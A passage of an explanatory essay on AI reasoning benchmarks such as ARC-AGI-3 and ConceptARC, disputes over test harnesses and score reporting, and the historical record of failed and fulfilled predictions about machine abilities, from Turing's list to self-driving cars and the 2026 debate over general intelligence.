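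Reasoning models made the largest jump. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within ARC Prize's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance in adapting to new tasks. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC tasks, which use the same format as the test but different rules.

All three methods use a lot of computation on each puzzle, whether by testing programs, retraining the network or writing out steps. GPT-3 had to answer almost directly from what it had learned in training, so its score of 0% was partly a result of how people used language models at the time.

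ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules. The best entry in that year's competition, which limited computing power, scored 24%. ARC Prize lists scores of 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. ARC-AGI-1 now barely distinguishes between the best models, since ten of those listed scored exactly 98.5%. The last few items may be faulty, or all ten models may make the same mistakes.

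### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-1 task gives the solver all the relevant information at once. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games, and nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

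The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the machine's number, squared. If the human baseline is 10 actions and a machine takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 40, it scores about 6%. A level it never finishes scores zero. This formula penalises machines that find the solution by trying everything. Later levels count for more than the introductory ones.

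Squaring also makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose four successive models need 80, 40, 20 and 10 actions on a level with a baseline of 10. Each is twice as efficient as the one before, but their scores are 1.6%, 6.3%, 25% and 100%.

The scores rose very quickly in 2026. These are results on ARC Prize's own standard test software:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | Under 1% |
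| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The June result comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Testing Opus 4.8 on the 55 unpublished games cost over $10,000, above ARC Prize's limit.

A score of 62.7% may already be better than a typical person's. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the public games. The comparison is rough because the unpublished set contains different games, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

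### How the earlier models failed

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 game recordings along with the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. The recordings showed where a model formed a hypothesis, abandoned a correct one, or stuck to a wrong one. One of the three common failures was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly identified the effect of a single action but misunderstood how the game worked as a whole.

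A false analogy can lead to this mistake. A player who sees blocks falling might assume that a full row will vanish, as in Tetris, although the new game has no such rule. The player is right that the blocks fall, but has also carried over a connected set of rules that doesn't apply. A model that has read about thousands of games has many such sets to choose from, so its knowledge can mislead it. According to Gentner's theory, analogy is useful because it carries over a system of relations, but the player has to check that system against the new case and drop it when it fails.

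Astra seems to have been much better at building a picture of each game. ARC Prize found that it wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. In one game, its notes listed the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of several moving parts, along with which controls performed each operation.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result vindicating but thought the key question was how robust the ability is. The scores alone don't show this. One could test it by changing the controls or a rule halfway through a game and counting how many actions the model takes to revise its notes. A model with a good understanding of the game should change only the part that no longer fits.

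### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference was the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap remained when both used maximum effort, with scores of 62.7% and 98.6%.

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next. When the record of a game gets too long, this harness replaces the older part with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

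In July, OpenAI had criticized the standard approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

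Astra's results suggest that memory was most of its problem too. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. The model could evidently infer the rules of nearly all the games, but often couldn't apply them after losing its earlier work. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

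OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that customers use, because it trains its models to work with their memory intact. ARC Prize wants to test every model with the same plain harness. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize told OpenAI that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Otherwise, a company could raise its score by improving the software around the model without changing the model itself.

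ARC Prize's position is better for comparing models. The figures that spread most widely after the launch, Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, came from different harnesses. TNW admits that it printed this comparison. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

But the higher figure is more relevant to whether machines can infer the rules of unfamiliar games. A network with a memory is still a machine, just as GPT-4 with a code tool was in the dispute over letter strings. The adapter gives Astra back its own earlier work and, as far as ARC Prize's description shows, adds no information about the games. People also need to remember their plans from one move to the next to play well.

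This reasoning wouldn't apply to a harness if its programmers had built in their own knowledge of how such games work. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, and Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% for the same model. The Strands harness records every move in a log file that the model can consult, and lets it plan several actions ahead. If that is all the help Opus 5 got, a model from July could already play the games nearly perfectly, and the date in the table above is too late. But this is a company's claim about its own product, and it would need an independent test on unpublished games.

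A company may also get a high score by running the test many times and publishing the best result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in TNW, call such practices "benchmaxxing". Here, choosing the best run could explain only about a point of the score, since the adapter scores hardly varied.

### Results since September

Several models now score above 97%. On ARC Prize's list, Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%. The list doesn't show which harness each model used. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the adapter result and not the standard one, so the later scores probably come from adapters too. They don't belong in the table of standard scores.

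The same list shows that skill with still grids doesn't guarantee skill with games:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.05% |

Sonnet and Inkling score nearly the same on the grids, but Sonnet's score on the games is 28 times as high. Different harnesses may explain some of this gap, but a model that infers most rules from prepared examples can evidently fail when it has to find its own evidence. Exploring is a separate skill from inferring rules, much as retrieving an analogy is separate from applying one.

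A model with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may still be weak at other tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports complaints that the model stops during long tasks to ask odd questions and sometimes repeats steps in a loop. The model's score on an independent coding index was the same as its predecessor's. User complaints are weak evidence, but the coding score suggests that whatever raised the ARC-AGI-3 result from 99.9% to 100% did little for programming.

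ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI tests sample a small part of that ability, and people wrote them to be easy to score. Marcus expects models to do best where a program can check the answer and to have more trouble with open-ended tasks.

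Once a test is famous, its puzzles may also become less unfamiliar to models. A company can build thousands of similar games and train its models on them. The models would then know the kind of game, even though each game in the test was still new to them. The scores don't show how much this training contributed. Such practice may matter, because each new version of the test brought scores down sharply, even for models that did well on the previous one. But the recoveries have become faster. Language models took more than four years to get from 0% to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and about six months to get from under 1% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3.

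### Right answers from the wrong rule

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. Consider this invented puzzle, again with digits for colours:

- 1 4 9 becomes 4
- 3 5 6 becomes 5
- 7 2 8 becomes what?

Most people who saw the colours would pick the one in the middle, which is 2. But in both examples the digit in the middle position is also the middle one by size, and a solver who chose by size would answer 7. The designer assigned the digits to the colours arbitrarily, so the size of a digit has no meaning. If the last row were 2 7 8, both rules would give 7, and nobody could tell from the answer which rule the solver had used.

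Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested for this with ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC. Its 480 problems cover 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten rules per concept and three test grids per rule. They asked three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) to produce the grid for each problem and state their rule in words.

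The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule "correct-intended" if it used the puzzle's concept, "correct-unintended" if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle, Claude gave the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number where sizes were equal, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude and Gemini used rules about how often each number appeared and which was second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

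When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models produced correct grids at least as often as people did, but their stated rules captured the intended concept considerably less often. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can substantially overestimate a model's abstract reasoning. A model may not have used the rule it stated, so they compared the rules with the grids. The two agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined, including cases where the grid was wrong.

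The text format probably accounts for some of the unintended rules. People saw colours, which have no numerical order, while the models were given digits and were not told that their order was irrelevant. One could test this by giving the same puzzle several times, with the digits reassigned among the colours each time. A model that relies on the size of the digits would change its answer, while a model that uses position would not.

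Any small set of examples fits many rules, so Beger and colleagues don't regard unintended rules as mistakes. Some of GPT-4's "errors" on letter-string puzzles likewise followed a rule that fitted the example. Unintended rules still matter in practice, because they often stop working when the situation changes and because a person who shows a machine a few examples needs it to draw the conclusion they had in mind. Examples that fit several rules are ambiguous in the same way as words with several meanings.

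Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 make it harder to succeed with a bad rule, because the player sees the result of every action and can soon tell when a prediction is false. A high score is good evidence that the model's rules predict what will happen, but it doesn't show that they are the rules a person would state. To find that out, someone would have to repeat the ConceptARC grading with Astra or a model of similar strength.

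### More puzzles for each concept

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen its puzzles in training. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, therefore built a program that generates new puzzles. It combines a layout (what is in the grid), a selector (which objects the rule affects) and an action (what happens to them). For example, it can take a frame with dots around and inside it, select the dots inside and turn them green. The team made 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts, checked all 1,600 by hand and gave each ten test grids.

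The tests covered only models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. Its score varied by concept, with 83% on tasks about the centre of something but only 40% on order and 33% on counting. Each model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the tasks.

Mondorf and colleagues take this last figure as a sign that models struggle to solve tasks consistently. Models may often have a rule that works for some grids and not for others, but careless errors could also produce this figure. Suppose a model finds the right rule in 71% of tasks and then slips on 11% of the grids in those tasks. It would get about 63% of all grids right (0.71 × 0.89). With the right rule, it would have a 31% chance of getting ten grids in a row right (0.89¹⁰), so it would complete only about 22% of the tasks (0.71 × 0.31). Those figures are close to the real ones. Reading the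 stated rules, as Beger and colleagues did, would help to separate bad rules from slips.

The team also looked at the numbers inside the models as the models worked on the tasks. The patterns for different tasks grouped mainly by what the rule did to objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, rather than by ConceptARC's concepts. For example, the pattern for a task about moving objects inside a frame was more like the patterns for other tasks about moving objects than those for other tasks about frames. So these models do form abstractions that hold across quite different puzzles, but they don't organise them as the test's designers did. The designers' 16 concepts are one reasonable way to sort the puzzles, but people might also sort them by the action required.

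### Text and pictures

When Beger and colleagues gave the models the same puzzles as images, the format people had seen, the models' scores fell sharply. The table shows the share of correct grids at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Image | Image, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
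| People | – | 73.0% | – |

When the puzzles were shown as images, the models often couldn't tell how many rows and columns a grid had, and an answer of the wrong size was wrong even if the rule behind it was right. When they could run code, they used image-processing software to measure the picture, which helped o3 a good deal. Many of the rules they stated for images captured the intended concept even when the output grid was wrong. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability at abstraction on text and understated it on images, where much of the trouble was in seeing the grid and drawing the answer.

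These models are more than a year old, and their successors may see much better. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't show whether they do, because the game sends the model a text version of the screen after each action. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from images alone, which would be surprising for a model that couldn't see a grid properly. But FireRed came out in 2004, and the model may have learned from the many guides to it on the web. A better test would run ARC-AGI-3 with images instead of text and compare the models' scores with those of people, who play the games by sight.

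## What does the record of past predictions show?

Since the first computers, people have both underestimated and overestimated what machines would do. Some said machines would never do things that machines later did, and others set deadlines that passed without the promised machine. This record is a reason to be cautious about predicting, after a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3, that machines will soon overcome every remaining limit.

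### Turing's list

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing collected claims about what machines could never do. The sceptics he had in mind said a machine could never be kind or beautiful, show initiative or have a sense of humour. They said it could never know right from wrong, make a mistake, learn from experience, use words properly or think about itself. They also said it could never enjoy strawberries and cream, fall in love, make someone fall in love with it, behave in as many different ways as a person, or do something really new.

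Turing observed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of these machines' limitations to their very small storage.

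Turing's list is useful because he wrote it before anyone knew which of its claims would hold up. Some have plainly failed. Neural networks learn from examples, language models mostly use words properly, and machines clearly make mistakes. Some people say they have fallen in love with companion chatbots.

People still dispute whether machines can do "something really new." Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accept that language models have proved some open conjectures in mathematics, but attribute this to quickly searching and recombining known techniques. Most new proofs by people also combine known techniques, so this objection works only if it uses a standard for novelty that ordinary mathematicians would meet.

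The claims that machines will never fall in love or enjoy strawberries are harder to judge, because a machine could behave as if it did these things without feeling anything. Turing suspected that several of the claims on the list were really about consciousness. After more than seventy years, some of the claims have clearly failed, some are disputed, and some are claims nobody knows how to test.

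### Claims about limits, in the original

Most of the famous "nevers" turn out to be more guarded when one goes back to the original wording.

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) notes that ChatGPT now writes sonnets on demand, but questions whether that makes it intelligent. Jefferson would have questioned it too, because he required more than the writing itself. Anyone can check that machines write sonnets, but whether they feel anything is as open a question as it was in 1949.

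In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He expected the first program to do so to be generally intelligent, and as temperamental as a person. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Two months later, The New York Times quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, less than nineteen years later.

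In 2004, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied their argument about routine tasks to a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would replicate the driver's behaviour. In October 2010, Google announced that its experimental self-driving cars had driven 140,000 miles, though with a person at the wheel ready to take over.

The best-documented case is a bet about AI image generators. In June 2022, these programs could draw the things named in a request but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A commenter called Vitor thought the programs failed because they had no internal model of the world. He wrote that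 truly solving the problem "seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a $100 bet that Scott Alexander made about image models. The best model of 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at drawing each of five scenes, including one with a llama with a bell on its tail and another with a raven with a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

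Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but professional graders accepted only one of the five scenes. In January 2024 they accepted two from a newer model. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt, and the bet's judge agreed that Alexander had won.

So Vitor was wrong about what the task required, unless GPT-4o counts as a general intelligence. But the optimists expected success too early, since it took three years rather than Alexander's few months. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), users of the forecasting site gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy the graders in 2023, and none did.

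The terms of the bet were also rather lenient. A model that got only one picture in ten right would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at a scene (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a 77% chance of succeeding on three or more scenes out of five. The result would therefore show very little if GPT-4o had barely passed, but its five successes at the first attempt are much better evidence.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus grants that Alexander won the specific bet but denies that AI has solved compositionality, roughly the ability to understand or construct a whole from its parts. Alexander himself reports that GPT-4o got a harder request wrong, for an image of a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper with a given headline, with a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth.

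One failure on a long request can't settle whether a model has a skill. If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will draw three details correctly in 73% of its pictures but seven details in only 48%. The longer request could make the skill look unsolved even though the model is just as good at each detail. Someone could test for the skill by adding one detail at a time. A gradual decline in accuracy would suggest an imperfect version of the right skill, while a sudden collapse would suggest that the model had learned only common combinations.

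Alexander lists Marcus among the sceptics who were proved wrong, because Marcus published simple questions that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could not answer. In an exchange on Astral Codex Ten, someone points out that newer models handle those questions perfectly well. Marcus replies that his main claim, from 2022, was that scaling up training data alone would not solve reasoning or stop models from making things up. Reasoning models, which developers also train with reinforcement learning, are consistent with that claim, but they also show that the limit on pure scaling mattered less than it had seemed to.

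### Deadlines that passed

Optimists have usually erred by naming a date. The table gives some of the best-known cases.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a computer will fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | A disputed success in 2014, a clear one in 2025 |
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
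| Simon, 1965: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1985 | Not met |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Hospitals still train and hire radiologists |

Simon was one of the AI pioneers whose logic program Dreyfus criticised. His forecast about chess took four times as long to come true as he had predicted, and his forecast about all human work is still unfulfilled after three times as long as he allowed. He had good reason to be hopeful about chess, because early programs could already search through moves and faster computers would let them search further. Nobody in 1965 had a comparable method for most human work.

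Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also examine patients, carry out procedures and advise other doctors, so a forecast about image analysis alone was not enough to support his advice to stop training them.

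Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 people whose forecasts failed, including 12 with forecasts made since 2016. It concludes that they were rarely wrong about direction and more often wrong about confidence, scope or date. The list can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail, because it leaves out the ones that came true. The paper also shows why a forecast's original wording matters. Turing made his forecast conditional on computers having a certain amount of memory, and Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, disputed a famous magazine quotation attributed to him.

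Forecasters can make their errors easier to see by grading themselves in public. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on track. If that pace held, an event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after about 37 months (24 ÷ 0.65). That would be a much smaller error than Simon's. But the group had graded only the first few months of the scenario, and the later months depend on AI speeding up its own development, which is the hardest part to predict.

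The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) cites the futurist Roy Amara's law that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is the Global Positioning System. The American military launched the first satellites in 1978 to help it drop bombs accurately, but it first used the system operationally for this in 1991 and did not generally accept its value until the early 2000s. By then the system was spreading to uses its designers had never considered, such as synchronising electrical grids and deciding which seeds to plant in which part of a field.

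Amara's law is hard to test because it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts. Turing found that people who know only old machines see too many limits. Brooks also describes roughly the reverse mistake, where people imagine a machine that nobody can yet build and tend to see no limits to it. If Isaac Newton saw an iPhone, he would have no idea how it worked, and so no idea of its limits. He might suppose that, like a prism, it would work forever without being charged. Anyone who accepts step 4 of the argument, that no task is permanently out of reach, risks making this mistake.

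### Self-driving cars

People have made both kinds of error about driving. After Google's cars showed that self-driving was not hopeless, car executives began to predict when it would arrive. Keenable lists Carlos Ghosn of Nissan, who promised self-driving cars by the end of the 2010s, and Mark Fields of Ford, who promised cars without pedals by 2021. John Zimmer of the ride company Lyft predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Even with perfect self-driving cars, his forecast would have failed if people had wanted to keep their own cars.

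Engineers building self-driving cars had plenty of data on ordinary traffic, but not on unusual situations. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of strange event, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles. It will then meet some strange event every thousand miles on average, yet teaching it to handle one kind removes only a thousandth of the problem. Many of these events are also ambiguous. A police officer's wave may mean "go" or "stop there", and a traffic light may be dark because it is broken or because the whole district has lost power.

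The last of these happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes how a power cut left many intersections blocked by stationary cars belonging to Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company. Local rules require drivers to treat a dark signal as a stop sign. Waymo said its cars were designed to do this but sometimes asked a person to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and their requests arrived faster than the staff could answer.

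The cars had detected their own uncertainty and requested help, which language models mostly fail to do. But this works badly when all the cars need help at once. If staff can answer 600 requests an hour and the cars send 1,000, then 400 cars will be waiting after one hour, and the next one will wait 40 minutes. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions without help.

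This incident shows how a rare situation can stop a service, but not how much of the industry's delay such situations caused, and other things mattered too. General Motors suspended its driverless service, Cruise, in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. It closed the service permanently in December 2024. The accident was very unusual, but Brooks says Cruise had also not been entirely open about its safety problems.

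By the middle of 2026, paying passengers could ride without a driver in several American cities. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks counts five major cities for Waymo in 2025 and expects it to reach ten by the end of 2026. But Waymo cut back its freeway driving on 19 May after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars caused an hours-long traffic jam as crowds gathered for fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Amazon's Zoox covers a much smaller part of San Francisco, and Brooks thinks it isn't really available to the public there. He doesn't count Tesla's service, because a person sits in a front seat or follows in another car.

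Waymo's cars also depend on people. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote staff give the cars instructions, such as to turn left instead of right, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs like closing a door left open. A machine can drive a taxi through a busy city, which many people long doubted, but it can't yet do so everywhere or without human help.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has worked in AI since 1976 and has founded several robot companies. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions, which he has graded every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Many readers at the time thought he was very pessimistic, but he now thinks he was slightly too optimistic.

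He predicted, for example, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. He declared this correct in mid-2026, reasoning that Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in a single year. He also predicted that no deployed robot would carry a package from a van into a house before 2028, and he has seen no plausible demonstration of a robot doing so. He has also not seen a laboratory robot navigate the steps and clutter of an ordinary home, which he had thought possible from 2026.

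His record is impressive, but the form of his predictions helps him. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never, and wrong only if it happens before 2028. A forecaster who gave a probability for each year would be taking more risk.

Brooks also grades himself, and some of his verdicts are debatable. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling that prediction, although they are deep learning. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up point and destination, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo already offers something very close to this in San Francisco, but Brooks still lists the prediction as open. He argues that companies promised cars that would drive without human help and have delivered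 something else. He describes the promises fairly, but a passenger could reasonably say that his prediction was wrong by at least six years.

One of Brooks's "nevers" clearly still stands. He predicted that no robot in his lifetime would have any real idea of its own existence, or understand the existence of people as a six-year-old does. He defines "in my lifetime" as before 2050, so the claim is about what is out of reach in practice. He believes general intelligence in machines is possible in principle, but wonders whether people are clever enough to build it.

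### Why a list of failed "nevers" proves little

The failure of past predictions that AI would never do some task doesn't show that the next one will fail too. A false prediction is settled when a machine does the task, but waiting can't settle a true one, because a machine might always succeed next year. The list of settled predictions would therefore contain only failures whether half of all such predictions were true or none were.

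People also remember the failed predictions that make good stories. Few would repeat a sceptic's 1970 prediction that no robot would ever dress a patient, because nothing surprising has happened since. Turing's list is a better sample because he chose the items before anyone could know the results, and it includes several at which machines have not clearly succeeded.

The tasks machines learned to do first were probably the easier ones for them, so those successes are weaker evidence about the tasks that remain. Similarly, if a school sets exams in order of difficulty, passing the first five is weaker evidence that a student will pass the tenth than passing five chosen at random. Tasks that are easier for machines aren't necessarily easier for people. Machines wrote sonnets before they could reliably cross a cluttered living room, which hardly anybody expected in 1950.

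The failed claims show that people judge impossibility badly when they rely only on their imagination. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine the rules, and Vitor thought that combining objects correctly would take a general intelligence. These failures are good reason to discount an expert's feeling that something can't be done. They give no reason to discount a theorem, because none of the failed claims above rested on a proof.

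Optimists and pessimists can also read too much into a delay. Suppose that we give a 10% chance that some task is impossible for machines. If it is possible, we think that success is equally likely in each of the next 50 years. Twenty-five years then pass without success. If the task is impossible, this was certain to happen. If it is possible, there was a 50% chance of it. The new probability that the task is impossible is

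0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.18

So 25 years of failure raises the chance from 10% to only about 18%. After 40 years it would be 36%, and after 49 years 85%.

The last figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that machines will succeed within 50 years if the task is possible. If success could come at any time in the next 200 years, 25 years of failure would raise the 10% only to 11%. A long delay is good evidence of impossibility only if we had good reason to expect success sooner. When Simon's deadline for machines to do all human work passed in 1985, it was much more reasonable to doubt his timetable than to conclude that machines could never do the work.

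### Moving the goalposts or replacing a bad test?

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit researchers call the AI effect. This happened with chess and Go. According to Scientific American, Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" to keep humans distinct. The magazine's latest example is the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 clearly passed in 2025 with very little press coverage. Johnson reports that judges took the model for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they correctly identified the actual humans.

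The more charitable explanation is that the tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. Many abilities go together in people, so we can infer that someone who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly plan a trip. Brooks warns that this kind of inference fails for machines, which may do one task superbly without any of the abilities we would expect to accompany it in a person. Deep Blue is the clearest example. Hofstadter had wrongly expected a champion chess program to be generally intelligent. Since Deep Blue wasn't, it was sensible to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence, and it would have been a mistake to call Deep Blue a mind.

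We can sometimes tell the two explanations apart by checking what a critic said before the machine succeeded. Hofstadter warned in 2011 that engineers would beat the Winograd schemas without solving the problem of understanding, so he did not change his standard when they succeeded. A critic who called a test decisive and dropped it only after a machine passed should say what the machine still lacks in a way we can check, such as by naming a related task on which it fails.

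The Turing test has a mixed record. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at an event in London while pretending to be a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its mistakes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite it as a system that exploited superficial cues and gullible judges. That is a fair criticism of Turing's version of the test, which used average questioners and five-minute conversations. But GPT-4.5's success came with many of the other abilities that the test was supposed to indicate, such as writing programs and summarising contracts. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* asks how systems that beat people at advanced mathematics can still fail some elementary-school problems. The systems still have their other abilities, but such gaps are a reason to test more widely.

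### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

Chen and colleagues, whose three levels of intelligence appeared earlier, argued in Nature in February 2026 that AI has already achieved general intelligence. They use the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They argue that a system can meet this definition without being perfect, since no person is, and without mastering every subject, working like a human brain or surpassing people. As quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines in the same way.

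Their best point is that a critic who rejects a language model because it sometimes invents facts would have to explain why people with false memories still count as intelligent. They also complain that industry leaders set profit-based standards, such as perfect reliability, that no individual worker meets.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied in Nature that success on benchmarks doesn't amount to general intelligence. They cite an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models stayed confident. This is a useful, specific difference that resembles the models' habit of answering ambiguous questions without asking what was meant. Their economic evidence, a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years,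 is weaker because slow adoption could keep the gain that small even if the machines were very capable.

Another reply rejects the comparison with people. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict text statistically. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour, so we needn't suppose that they understand anything. He would accept that a system has general intelligence only if there were evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain what it does.

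Vannacci's rule excludes intelligent machines by definition, because a computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does, yet he says that such machines are possible in principle. By the same rule, a complete theory of the brain would show that nobody is intelligent. Knowing how engineers trained a network is also different from knowing what the network learned. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

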